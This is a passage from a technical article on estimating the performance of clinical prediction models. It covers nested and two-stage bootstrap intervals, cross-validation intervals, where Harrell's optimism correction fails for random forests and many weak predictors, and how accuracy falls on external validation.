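The AUC intervals differ slightly from Noma and colleagues' because the random draws differ. All four are nearly the same width, but the bottom two are slightly lower. For the slope, the nested interval is more than six times as wide as the two-stage one. From the two-stage interval, a reader would conclude that the model's risks are definitely too extreme, but the nested interval includes the ideal value of 1.

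The same happened with calibration-in-the-large, which compares the overall level of predicted risk with the actual one. The two-stage interval puts the odds of death within about 2% of the predicted odds on average, while the nested interval runs from 19% lower to 22% higher.

### Why the two-stage interval for the slope collapses

Suppose a model has one predictor, a blood test whose true coefficient is 1.0. By chance, the model fitted at one hospital has a coefficient of 1.2, and the model fitted at another has a coefficient of 0.85. On new patients, the first model has a calibration slope of 1.0/1.2 = 0.83, so its predicted risks are too extreme. The second has a slope of 1.0/0.85 = 1.18, so its predicted risks are not extreme enough.

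Neither hospital can tell from its own data whether its coefficient is too high or too low. Each model has a slope of exactly 1 on the patients it was fitted to, because the chance variation that distorted the coefficient is also in the outcomes used to check it. The bootstrap doesn't reveal the error either. It treats the fitted coefficient as the true one, so the refitted coefficients scatter around 1.2 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second, and the corrected slope comes out close to 1 at both.

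The corrected slope therefore hardly changes from sample to sample, even though the true slope of the final model does change. The two-stage bootstrap gives a narrow interval because it measures how much the corrected slope changes. That interval is reasonable for the average slope of all the models the procedure would produce, which is easy to estimate, but it leaves out nearly all the uncertainty about the model the hospital will use. Some of its width is just random noise from using a limited number of inner samples.

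### Coverage in 70 simulated settings

Takano and colleagues tested the methods in 70 settings, 21 modelled on the GUSTO-I data and 49 artificial, with 1 to 40 events per variable and 1,000 datasets per setting. For the calibration measures, coverage of the two-stage interval generally fell as the studies grew. In the artificial settings with 40 events per variable, coverage was about 15% to 20%, against a nominal 95%. With more patients, the interval and the spread of true slopes both narrow, but the interval narrows faster.

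At the same EPV, the nested error bootstrap had coverage of 93.3% to 95.5% for the calibration slope and intercept, compared with 89.9% to 95.3% for the optimism error bootstrap. The nested version also did best for the AUC when there were few events, and the differences between methods shrank as the number of events rose.

The cheaper version costs some width in small studies. In the main artificial setting, which had eight yes-or-no predictors and a true AUC of 0.75, its intervals compared with the nested ones as follows:

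| EPV | AUC | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% as wide | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 84% | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 40 | 97% | 99% | 96% |

The shortcut takes seconds to compute and is good enough for most purposes when there are ten or more events per variable. With fewer, its interval may be noticeably too narrow.

They also examined Harrell's asymmetric limits. For the calibration slope, the factor of 1.25 makes the interval 25% wider, so in large samples its coverage approaches 98.6% instead of 95%. In Harrell's simulation, the extra width made up for a small-sample shortfall, as coverage without it was only 87.5%. Takano and colleagues recommend a factor of 1 when researchers use the limits for several measures, which makes the limits almost the same as those from the optimism error bootstrap.

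These results apply to unpenalised logistic regression with predictors chosen in advance. Takano and colleagues did not study the lasso, tuning, variable selection or the .632 estimators, and their theory assumes that the number of predictors stays fixed as the number of patients grows. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* proves that the coverage of location-shifted intervals can fall to zero when the number of predictors grows along with the number of patients.

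### Intervals from cross-validation

Cross-validation has a similar problem because its usual confidence interval is too narrow. The standard error is calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the n patients' errors by √n, which assumes that the errors are independent. But in ten-fold cross-validation each patient is used to train nine of the models and test the tenth, so the errors are correlated. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 patients with 1,000 features, four of them useful, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

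Their remedy is the interval-building version of nested cross-validation, which measures how wrong cross-validation tends to be:

1. Hold out one fold and run ordinary cross-validation on the rest.
2. Fit a model to all the patients outside the held-out fold and calculate its average error on that fold.
3. Square the gap between the two estimates.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions, and average the squared gaps.

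The gap comes from the error of cross-validation, which the analyst wants to know, and from chance in the held-out fold, whose size the analyst can estimate from the spread of errors within the fold. The two are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add, and subtracting the second from the average squared gap leaves the first. If the average squared gap is 0.0100 and chance in the fold accounts for 0.0064, the mean squared error of cross-validation is 0.0036, which gives a standard error of 0.06. A final adjustment accounts for training on fewer patients.

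The interval is meant to cover the final model's error, and Bates and colleagues show how this affects its width. In ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated error and the final model's true error are independent for given predictor values, so their variances add. With 100 patients, 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the cross-validated error has a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the true errors of the possible final models have one of about 0.05. The combined standard deviation is roughly 0.174, so variation in the final model's true error widens the interval by only about 4%. As with the AUC, the choice of target matters far less here than it does for the calibration slope.

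One round with ten folds takes about 100 fits, and stable results need many rounds. Cao and Stringer developed their faster computation for penalised regression to reduce this computing time. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) extends the method to models of survival time.

If developers chose the best-scoring of many configurations, the confidence interval has to account for that choice. Resampling only that configuration's predictions centers the interval on its inflated score. BBC-CV avoids this problem and takes its interval from the percentiles of its out-of-bag scores. Paraschakis and colleagues compared nine methods on samples of 50 or 500 cases and concluded that BBC-CV and its faster version gave the best intervals.

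### How much shrinkage factors vary

Some developers use the corrected calibration slope as a shrinkage factor, multiplying the model's coefficients by it. In Harrell's simulation with 200 patients and 15 predictors, the corrected slope averaged 0.68, close to the true slope's average of 0.64. But the limits around the corrected slope averaged 0.41 and 1.00, so the right factor for a particular model could be anywhere from one that cuts the coefficients by more than half to one that leaves them unchanged.

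Sample-size formulas usually target an average calibration slope of 0.9. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, argue that this is not enough, because models built from samples of the recommended size can have very different slopes. They propose choosing the sample size so that the slope has, for example, an 80% chance of falling between 0.85 and 1.15. Under the existing formulas that chance can be low, especially for models with few predictors, for which the formulas require fewer patients.

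The width of the nested interval for the 17-predictor GUSTO-I model implies that the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.076. If the slopes of repeated models average 0.9 with that spread, about 75% of them fall between 0.85 and 1.15. Multiplying the coefficients by 0.9 raises the average slope to 1 and the share to about 92%. Pavlou and colleagues also found that shrinkage tends to improve the chance of an acceptable model. Shrinkage corrects the average tendency to overfit, but not chance variation in the particular sample. In the example with one blood test, both hospitals would apply nearly the same shrinkage factor, although one model's coefficient should be reduced and the other's increased.

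This calculation assumes that the developers know the factor, whereas in reality they estimate it from the same patients. Takano and colleagues' main artificial setting gives an idea of how much the estimate moves when the correction is repeated on bootstrap samples:

| EPV | Patients | Typical change in the estimated factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 640 | 0.023 |
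| 40 | 2,560 | 0.008 |

At an EPV of 1, a few extreme values made the average change larger than the factor itself. *Single-fit inference* also cites a 2026 study by Pate and colleagues, which found that bootstrap shrinkage factors varied substantially in small samples. Shrinkage is therefore least reliable when samples are small, which is also when it is most needed.

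## Where bootstrap correction fails

Harrell's correction is accurate for ordinary regression with many patients per predictor. It fails to remove much of the optimism when a model fits its training patients almost perfectly, as random forests often do. It also leaves some optimism in logistic regression when the predictors are numerous and weak. If the corrected score is far from the truth, a confidence interval around it is of little use.

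### A classifier that memorises its training patients

Suppose a researcher flips a coin to give each of 1,000 patients a diagnosis, then builds a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar training patient. Every training patient is most similar to themselves, so the classifier gets all 1,000 right. Its apparent accuracy is 100%, but its accuracy on new patients is 50%.

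Harrell's correction gives the following result:

1. A bootstrap sample contains about 632 of the 1,000 patients. The new classifier has an accuracy of 100% on that sample.
2. On the original patients, the new classifier gets those 632 right, plus about half of the other 368. That makes 632 + 184 = 816, or 81.6%.
3. The estimated optimism is 100 − 81.6 = 18.4 points, although the true optimism is 50.
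4. The corrected accuracy is 100 − 18.4 = 81.6%.

The out-of-bag accuracy is 50%, so the .632 estimate is 0.368 × 100 + 0.632 × 50 = 68.4%. The .632+ estimate also uses the no-information accuracy, which is 50% here. The relative overfitting rate R is therefore (50 − 100)/(50 − 100) = 1, the weight on the out-of-bag score is 0.632/(1 − 0.368) = 1, and the estimate is 50%.

Adding more patients or bootstrap samples would not correct the 81.6% estimate, because each bootstrap sample would still contain about 63.2% of the original patients. Repeating the whole pipeline doesn't help either, because this pipeline has no selection or tuning to repeat.

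Efron and Tibshirani ran this experiment with very small samples, and the average accuracies agree closely with the calculation except for .632+:

| Method | Calculated | 14 cases, 5 useless predictors | 20 cases, 2 useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's correction | 81.6% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| .632 | 68.4% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| .632+ | 50% | 58.7% | 56.1% |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 50% | 50.4% | 48.7% |
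| True accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The .632+ estimate stays above 50% in these samples because it can never be worse than chance.

The problem remains when predictors are useful. For any classifier that makes no mistakes on its training patients, Harrell's corrected error is 36.8% of the out-of-bag error. In another of Efron and Tibshirani's experiments, with 14 cases and one informative predictor out of five, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a true accuracy of 71%. Harrell's correction gave 89%, .632 gave 81% and .632+ gave 74%, while leave-one-out cross-validation was right on average.

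### Why random forests come close to memorising

Few researchers would use a nearest-neighbour classifier to diagnose patients, but many use random forests, which average the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample, so each patient is used to train about 63% of the trees. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* that when trees grow until their final groups contain only a few patients, each diseased patient ends up in an almost entirely diseased group in the trees that trained on them. The forest therefore gives diseased training patients a risk of at least about 0.63 and healthy ones a risk of at most about 0.37, so it ranks nearly all of them correctly.

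The same reasoning shows what Harrell's correction does to a forest built on coin-flip diagnoses. Suppose there are enough useless predictors that the forest gives every new patient a risk close to 0.5. Each bootstrap forest then ranks the original patients as follows:

- In 40% of the pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, the forest trained on both, and it ranks them correctly.
- In 46.5%, it trained on only one. It still ranks them correctly, because a new patient's risk of about 0.5 is below every diseased training patient's and above every healthy one's.
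- In 13.5%, it trained on neither, and it ranks half of these pairs correctly.

The AUC on the original patients is therefore about 0.40 + 0.465 + 0.07 = 0.93. The apparent AUC and the AUC on the bootstrap sample are both 1, so the corrected AUC is also 0.93, although the model's true AUC is 0.5.

A near-perfect apparent score doesn't mean that the forest is bad. Barreñada and colleagues trained models to sort ovarian tumours into five types, using 5,900 women for training and 2,498 for testing. They scored the models with a multi-outcome version of the AUC, on which guessing gets 0.2. The forest scored 0.97 in training and 0.56 in testing, while a regression model scored 0.52 in both. In a second dataset, on types of stroke, the forest fell from 0.89 in training to 0.35 in testing, where the regression model scored 0.41. The forest's training score was close to perfect in both datasets,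 so it couldn't be used to tell which model was better.

They also simulated 192 settings with training sets of 200 or 4,000 patients. The forests' training AUC was usually between 0.97 and 1. On new patients, their AUC fell short of the best possible by a median of only 0.025, but by 0.13 in the worst setting.

Maps of the predicted risks show why the loss is often small. The forest produces a narrow spike of high risk around each isolated diseased patient in the training data. A new patient rarely has nearly the same predictor values as one of these patients, so most spikes do little harm. But Harrell's method scores each bootstrap forest on the original patients, and about 63% of them were in that forest's training data, so the spikes still inflate the score.

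Correcting the calibration slope is also a problem with random forests, because their training slope isn't fixed at 1 as it is in logistic regression. In Barreñada and colleagues' simulations, the forests' median training slopes ranged from 1.10 to 19.4 and were almost unrelated to the slopes on new patients (correlation −0.11).

### A suicide risk model built on 9.6 million visits

In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested the correction on records from seven American health systems. The task was prognostic rather than diagnostic: predicting whether a patient would die by suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. They built a random forest with over a hundred predictors on 9,610,318 visits from 2009 to 2014 and tested it on 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to 2017. They drew 500 bootstrap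 samples of patients rather than visits, so that all of a patient's visits stayed together.

| Estimate for the forest built on all the visits | AUC | 95% interval | Share of suicides among the 10% of visits with the highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap correction | 0.878 | 0.861 to 0.890 | 63.2% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.812 to 0.851 | 50.5% |
| Later patients | 0.811 | 0.768 to 0.849 | 53.0% |

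The bootstrap interval lies entirely above the interval for later patients. A health system that used the bootstrap estimate to plan follow-up for the riskiest tenth of visits would expect to reach 63% of the visits that precede a suicide, but the true figure is closer to half.

The correction would also have led to a wrong choice between models. Coley and colleagues built a second forest on a random half of the patients, and its AUC on the other half was 0.846. That looks clearly worse than the corrected AUC of 0.878 for the forest built on all the data, but on later patients the two forests performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.814 and 0.811.

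Part of the drop to 0.811 may reflect differences between earlier and later patients. For example, the share with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, rose from 4.2% to 11.0%. Cross-validation is the fairer benchmark because it uses the same patients as the bootstrap, and the two estimates differ by 0.046.

Coley and colleagues also tuned the forest once and kept its settings fixed in every bootstrap sample, rather than repeating the full pipeline. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the cross-validated AUC comes from the same tuning run and also isn't corrected for picking the best of 12 combinations of settings.

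The researchers suspected that the correction failed because bootstrap samples overlap with the original patients, but they didn't design the study to separate the effects of the algorithm, the rare outcome, the sample size and the number of predictors. The rarity of suicide may explain how the model could overfit such a large dataset. About 24 in every 100,000 visits preceded a suicide (2,318 of 9.6 million). The trees' final groups could be as small as 50,000 visits, and an average group of that size contains about 12 visits that preceded a suicide, so its estimated risk is based on only a few deaths.

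### A myeloma model with an apparent AUC of 1

A diagnostic example is *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* (Erdoğdu, Gül and colleagues, September 2026), which used age, sex and 13 routine blood measurements to identify multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. All 422 patients had been referred to a blood specialist because a doctor suspected the disease, and 203 had it. The researchers trained several algorithms on 295 patients and kept the other 127 for testing.

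The random forest had an apparent AUC of 1.000. The optimism estimated from 1,000 bootstrap samples was 0.011, so the corrected AUC was 0.989. Cross-validation repeated ten times gave 0.950, and the held-out patients gave 0.955. The share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly is 1 minus the AUC, which was about 1% after bootstrap correction but about 5% in both cross-validation and the held-out patients.

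The estimate of 0.011 is close to what the overlap alone would produce. If a bootstrap forest has an AUC of 0.95 on the 13.5% of pairs in which it has seen neither patient, and ranks all other pairs correctly, its AUC on the original patients is 1 − 0.135 × 0.05 = 0.993. The real bootstrap forests averaged 0.989. The 95% interval for the corrected AUC, 0.982 to 0.995, excluded both the cross-validated and the held-out AUC. It was narrow because the bootstrap forests all had nearly the same inflated score.

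Erdoğdu and colleagues warn that tree ensembles reproduce their training data almost perfectly, which makes the estimate of optimism too small, and they treat the held-out results as their main estimates. They repeated the imputation, scaling and model fitting in each bootstrap sample, but note that leaving out the model selection may have made the corrected figures even more favourable. A forest that fits its training data this closely would give much the same corrected AUC whether or not the model selection was repeated.

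Zhang and colleagues' forest for newborns on ventilators shows a similar gap between the corrected and cross-validated AUCs.

### Fifteen thousand gene measurements

Overlap is also a problem for penalised regression when predictors far outnumber patients. In *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues (2025) simulated patients with head and neck cancer, based on 76 real patients. Each simulated patient had an age, sex, tumour stage, infection status for a virus linked to these cancers, and 15,000 gene transcripts, of which 200 affected the risk of relapse or death. The researchers generated 100 datasets at each of five sizes from 50 to 1,000 patients, fitted penalised survival models, and compared ways of estimating the AUC at three years.

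Their "conventional bootstrap" is the "simple bootstrap" mentioned earlier, not Harrell's correction. The simple bootstrap averages the bootstrap models' scores on the original patients without subtracting any optimism.

The ranges in the table cover three kinds of penalty: one close to the lasso, one close to ridge regression and one in between. The AUC on independent data comes from 1,000 separate simulated patients.

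| Patients | Independent data | Conventional bootstrap | .632+ | Repeated five-fold cross-validation | Nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.52 to 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

With 50 patients, the conventional bootstrap estimated AUCs of 0.85 to 0.91, but the AUC on independent data was close to 0.5. Even a model with the true coefficients would have reached only 0.82, so no model could average as high as the bootstrap estimates. As the number of patients grows, the bootstrap estimate falls even though the models improve.

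Harrell's subtraction might not have helped much. The corrected score is the bootstrap models' average score on the original patients, minus the difference between their average score on their own samples and the apparent score. If the models fit any set of training patients almost perfectly, their score on their own samples and the apparent score are both close to 1, so there is almost nothing to subtract. The ridge-like models probably came close to this with 50 patients, since their bootstrap AUC of 0.91 is near the 0.93 calculated above for a forest on pure noise. The lasso-like models keep fewer transcripts and had lower bootstrap AUCs, so the subtraction would probably have made more difference to them.

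Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues describe .632+ as too pessimistic, especially with 50 to 100 patients, but their figures don't support that for small samples. With 100 patients, its estimated AUC of 0.50 to 0.51 matches the result on independent data. It appeared too low because they compared it with the true model's AUC of 0.82, which no model built from 100 patients could approach. With 500 and 1,000 patients, the .632+ estimate was slightly too low.

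They recommend simple or nested cross-validation, and the table supports that. A single 70/30 split also gave about the right AUC on average, but with 50 patients its AUC had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.18 across datasets.

### Logistic regression with many weak predictors

Clinical researchers have tested Harrell's correction most thoroughly on logistic regression. But in November 2026, Seyoung Park and Eun Ryung Lee proved in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* that the correction can stay biased however many bootstrap samples the analyst draws. Classical theory keeps the number of predictors fixed while the number of patients grows, so the optimism and any error in estimating it both disappear. Park and Lee let the number of predictors grow in proportion to the number of patients, for example one predictor for every 25 patients at every study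 size.

The clearest case is a model whose predictors carry no signal. With p useless, normally distributed predictors, n patients and balanced outcomes, the optimism of the AUC is approximately √(p/(πn)) when p/n is small. For 20 such predictors and 500 patients, the optimism is about √(0.04/π) = 0.113, so the apparent AUC is about 0.613 when the true AUC is 0.5.

This optimism comes from chance differences between the average diseased and the average healthy patient, which the regression adds up over the 20 predictors. The bootstrap treats these chance differences as real. Each bootstrap sample adds new chance differences of about the same total size, which are unrelated to the original ones. Unrelated differences combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the total is √2 times as large as the original differences alone. This gives the scores of an average bootstrap model:

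- On its own sample, the AUC exceeds 0.5 by √2 × 0.113 = 0.160, which makes it 0.660.
- On the original patients, only the original differences count. They account for a share 1/√2 of the new model's direction, so the AUC exceeds 0.5 by 0.113/√2 = 0.080, which makes it 0.580.
- The estimated optimism is 0.660 − 0.580 = 0.080.
- The corrected AUC is 0.613 − 0.080 = 0.533.

The correction removes 1/√2 of the optimism, or about 71%, and leaves 29%. The number of bootstrap samples doesn't affect this result, and doubling both patients and predictors changes nothing. The example has 250 diseased patients and 12.5 events per variable, which satisfies the usual rule of thumb. An AUC of 0.533 wouldn't impress a clinician, but it could lead a researcher to believe that a panel of worthless markers contains a weak signal.

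intobioinformatics' *Part 5*, a blog post with code, contains a rougher demonstration that anyone can rerun. It simulates 100 patients with 2 to 100 noise predictors and fits logistic regressions with and without a lasso penalty. The corrected AUC for the lasso was highly inflated. The post uses only one simulated dataset for each number of predictors, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it precisely.

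The bias shrinks when the predictors carry real information. Park and Lee simulated 1,000 patients, half of them with the outcome, and measured the average error of each estimate:

| Signal | Predictors | Events per variable | AUC on new patients | Error, Harrell | Error, .632 | Error, ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50 | 10 | 0.713 | +0.006 | +0.008 | −0.006 |
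| Moderate | 200 | 2.5 | 0.657 | +0.047 | +0.045 | −0.011 |
| Weak | 50 | 10 | 0.546 | +0.024 | +0.031 | −0.006 |
| Weak | 100 | 5 | 0.534 | +0.046 | +0.055 | −0.004 |
| Weak | 200 | 2.5 | 0.524 | +0.081 | +0.089 | 0.000 |

With 2,000 patients and 200 weak predictors, Harrell's error was again +0.046, the same as with 1,000 patients and 100 predictors.

Bootstrap correction works much better for the Brier score. In the example with 20 useless predictors, the score's optimism is about 0.02 before correction and about 0.0008 after. The correction works worse for the calibration slope. The true slope is 0 because the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, but the corrected slope is about 0.5. A developer who uses the corrected slope as a shrinkage factor would therefore only halve coefficients that should be zero.

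### Intervals that never contain the true value

The location-shifted interval is more biased than the corrected score. In the example, its percentiles centre on 0.660, and subtracting the estimated optimism of 0.080 moves the centre to 0.580. The corrected AUC is 0.533, and the true AUC is 0.5. With 500 patients, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.63 and misses the true value.

As a study grows with the ratio of predictors to patients held fixed, the interval gets narrower but its centre doesn't move. Park and Lee proved that its coverage then falls to zero if the centre differs from the true performance. In their simulations with ten patients per predictor, the nominal 95% intervals for the AUC contained the true value in at most 5% of datasets. For the Brier score with a weak signal, coverage was 8% with 600 patients and 0% with 1,200. The corrected Brier score in those simulations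 was off by only −0.003 to −0.005, but the intervals were centred almost 0.03 too low.

### Correcting the scores from a single fit

Park and Lee's alternative removes the optimism from each patient's score, without any resampling:

1. Fit the logistic regression once, to all the patients.
2. For each patient, calculate the residual r, which is the predicted risk minus the outcome, and v = risk × (1 − risk).
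3. Find the number λ for which the average of λv/(1 + λv) over all patients equals p/n.
4. Add λ × r to each patient's predicted log-odds.
5. Calculate the AUC and the other measures from the adjusted scores and the real outcomes.

The residual is negative for diseased patients and positive for healthy ones, so step 4 lowers the scores of diseased patients and raises those of healthy patients. This undoes the influence of each patient's outcome on their own prediction, and that influence is the source of optimism in Efron's covariance formula. The developers still release the original model and use the adjusted scores only to evaluate it.

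In the example with 20 useless predictors, all the predicted risks are close to 0.5, so v is about 0.25. Solving 0.25λ/(1 + 0.25λ) = 0.04 gives λ = 0.167. The diseased patients' log-odds are on average 0.16 higher than the healthy patients', entirely by chance. The average absolute residual is about 0.48, so each group moves 0.167 × 0.48 = 0.08 towards the other. This closes the gap, and the estimated AUC falls to about 0.5.

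In the simulations in the table above, the average error of this method's AUC was between −0.004 and 0.004. Its 95% intervals for the Brier score and log loss contained the true value in 93% to 97% of datasets. Park and Lee don't derive an interval for the AUC.

The method depends on strong assumptions. The proofs require a correct logistic model, fitted without a penalty or variable selection, and predictors that follow a joint normal distribution, apart from a small fixed number that may be binary or skewed. The estimates can be biased for some other distributions. A finite fit must also exist, and there is none when some combination of predictors perfectly separates the diseased patients from the healthy ones.

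Park and Lee tried the method on real predictors from SUPPORT, a study of 9,105 seriously ill adults in hospital, 2,360 of whom died there. They repeatedly drew training samples, fitted a logistic regression with 34 terms, including curved effects for eight measurements, and compared each estimated AUC with the AUC in the remaining patients:

| Training patients | Deaths per term (approximate) | Average error, Harrell | Average error, single fit |
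|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 13 | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| 680 | 5 | +0.007 | −0.001 |
| 340 | 2.6 | +0.017 | −0.005 |
| 170 | 1.3 | +0.076 | +0.012 |

With 170 patients, 49% of the bootstrap models had no finite fit. Resampling makes separation more likely because each bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct patients than the original data. The single-fit method also had problems at this size, and its 95% intervals for log loss had only 77% coverage in a related simulation based on the same data.

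For such cases Park and Lee offer a version for ridge regression, which always has a finite fit if both outcomes occur. It approximates leave-one-out cross-validation from one fit and doesn't require normal predictors or a correct model. However, it estimates only log loss. Its intervals had 95% to 96% coverage on repeated samples from SUPPORT and from a diabetes dataset, with as few as 100 patients. The calculation took less than a thousandth of a second, about 200 times faster than 200 bootstrap fits. Developers have to fix the penalty in advance, or choose it from a short list and widen the interval accordingly.

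### How far the criticism reaches

Researchers validated Harrell's method for regression models with moderate numbers of predictors, provided that developers repeat the full pipeline. The SUPPORT results support this use of the method, with an error of only 0.001 at 13 deaths per term, as do Iba and colleagues' simulations with about ten or more events per candidate predictor. Coley and colleagues accept this earlier evidence but note that it came from logistic regression with a handful of predictors, in small samples, for outcomes that affected at least 1% of patients.

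The applied studies also didn't test the method exactly as its proponents describe it. Coley and colleagues didn't repeat the tuning, Erdoğdu and colleagues didn't repeat the model selection, and Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues didn't subtract the optimism.

But repeating more steps would not have fixed the main problem. The nearest-neighbour classifier and Park and Lee's logistic regression have no tuning or selection to repeat, and the correction is still biased for both. In the earlier example of 20 features picked from 5,000 random ones, repeating the selection still gave a corrected AUC of 0.84. Repeating every step is enough for a regression with a modest number of candidate predictors, but not for models that can fit almost any set of training patients.

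Developers can detect the problem without fitting more models by testing each bootstrap model on its out-of-bag patients. An out-of-bag AUC far below the corrected AUC is a warning, though some gap is normal because out-of-bag scores are usually pessimistic. Coley and colleagues suggest comparing the corrected score with an out-of-sample estimate such as cross-validation. An apparent AUC of 1.000 is reason enough to disregard the corrected AUC.

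Few tests cover other flexible algorithms. In the myeloma study, gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, had a corrected AUC of 0.984 and a held-out AUC of 0.954, almost the same gap as for the random forest. R-bloggers' *Part 6*, from the same series of posts as the noise simulation, describes an informal test in which the bias was much worse for random forests and boosted trees than for the lasso.

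There is even less evidence on neural networks, and Coley and colleagues listed boosting and neural networks as open questions in 2023. The mechanism doesn't depend on the algorithm, so a network that fits all its training patients perfectly should get an inflated corrected score for the same reason as the nearest-neighbour classifier. Bootstrap correction also takes much longer than ten-fold cross-validation for such a network, because training is slow and the bootstrap needs hundreds of extra fits instead of ten.

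## What no reuse of the same patients can reveal

Even a correction that removed all the optimism would estimate the AUC only for new patients from the same population, meaning people examined at the same hospitals, in the same years and on the same scanners. Cross-validation and the bootstrap reuse the patients the developers already have, so if nobody in the study was examined on a certain type of scanner, no fold or bootstrap sample will include anyone who was.

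A model can therefore have an accurate internal estimate of its AUC and still predict risks poorly in another population. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one with a bootstrap-corrected AUC of 0.849. Its AUC was 0.861 on 240 patients from a separate dataset, so the corrected estimate of how well it ranked patients was accurate. But its predicted risks were poorly calibrated for those patients, probably because the two populations differed.

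### How far performance falls at other hospitals

Few researchers used to test their models on external data. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review of deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, found external validation in 77 of 535. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms. Of these, 81% did worse on external data, and 24% scored at least 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

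Newer reviews give similar figures. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that warn of sepsis, death and other deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 had tested a model at a hospital not involved in building it. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) searched for CT and MRI studies that reported both internal and external results and found six.

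| Review | Models | Typical change in AUC | Share that lost about 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 86 radiology algorithms | not pooled | 49% |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | intensive care models from 82 studies | −0.037 (average) | 49.5% |
| Suleman and colleagues | 6 CT and MRI models | about −0.03 (median) | none of the 4 with both AUCs |

Results varied widely around the averages. In the intensive care studies, the change ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, and 5.5% of the models gained more than 0.05.

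Part of the 0.037 drop is probably selection bias. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one with the best internal result, which is too high on average for the reasons given earlier. Other features of the data make the drop look smaller. Researchers who plan an external test may build more robust models, and 36 of the 84 studies used only two public American databases. AUC can also understate the loss in performance. In a 2019 sepsis competition that Rockenschaub and colleagues cite, the models' AUCs fell only slightly at a new hospital, but they scored worse there than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

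Reviews from autumn 2026 give no sign that the problem is going away. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a review of models that predict how tumours respond to treatment, found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones fell. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists several models that kept their accuracy on outside data, but also one voice model whose AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78.

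Some comparisons of internal and external validation pool different sets of models, so they don't measure how much any one model's performance drops in new patients. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* reports a pooled AUC of 0.839 across 81 models in internal validation and 0.830 across 13 models in external validation.

### A different mix of patients

A model's AUC depends on which patients it has to tell apart. Suppose a score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. It averages 0 in healthy volunteers, 0.5 in people who have similar symptoms from another illness, 1 in early disease and 2 in advanced disease. The AUC for two groups is Φ(difference/√2), which gives:

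| Patients with the disease | Compared with | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Healthy volunteers | 0.92 |
| Advanced | Similar symptoms, other illness | 0.86 |
| Early | Healthy volunteers | 0.76 |
| Early | Similar symptoms, other illness | 0.64 |

The score is the same in all four rows. A study that recruits advanced cases and healthy volunteers will get 0.92, and cross-validation will confirm it because every fold is drawn from the same two groups. But doctors need the model for patients like those in the last row.

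Suleman and colleagues describe a neural network for detecting neck fractures on CT scans. In an older group of trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, meaning that false alarms among people without a fracture rose from 6% to 30%. Age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may explain this. The study was small, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

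Badly chosen controls can make the task almost trivial. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a COVID-19 study from Lombardy, points out that most published papers on the subject took their non-COVID images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5. The COVID patients were usually adults. A network could score well in every cross-validation fold of such data just by telling children from adults.

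External data can be unrepresentative too. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, which covers 22 tests of lung cancer models, criticises small, unrepresentative and case-control datasets. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions a public breast ultrasound dataset of very straightforward examples.

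### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

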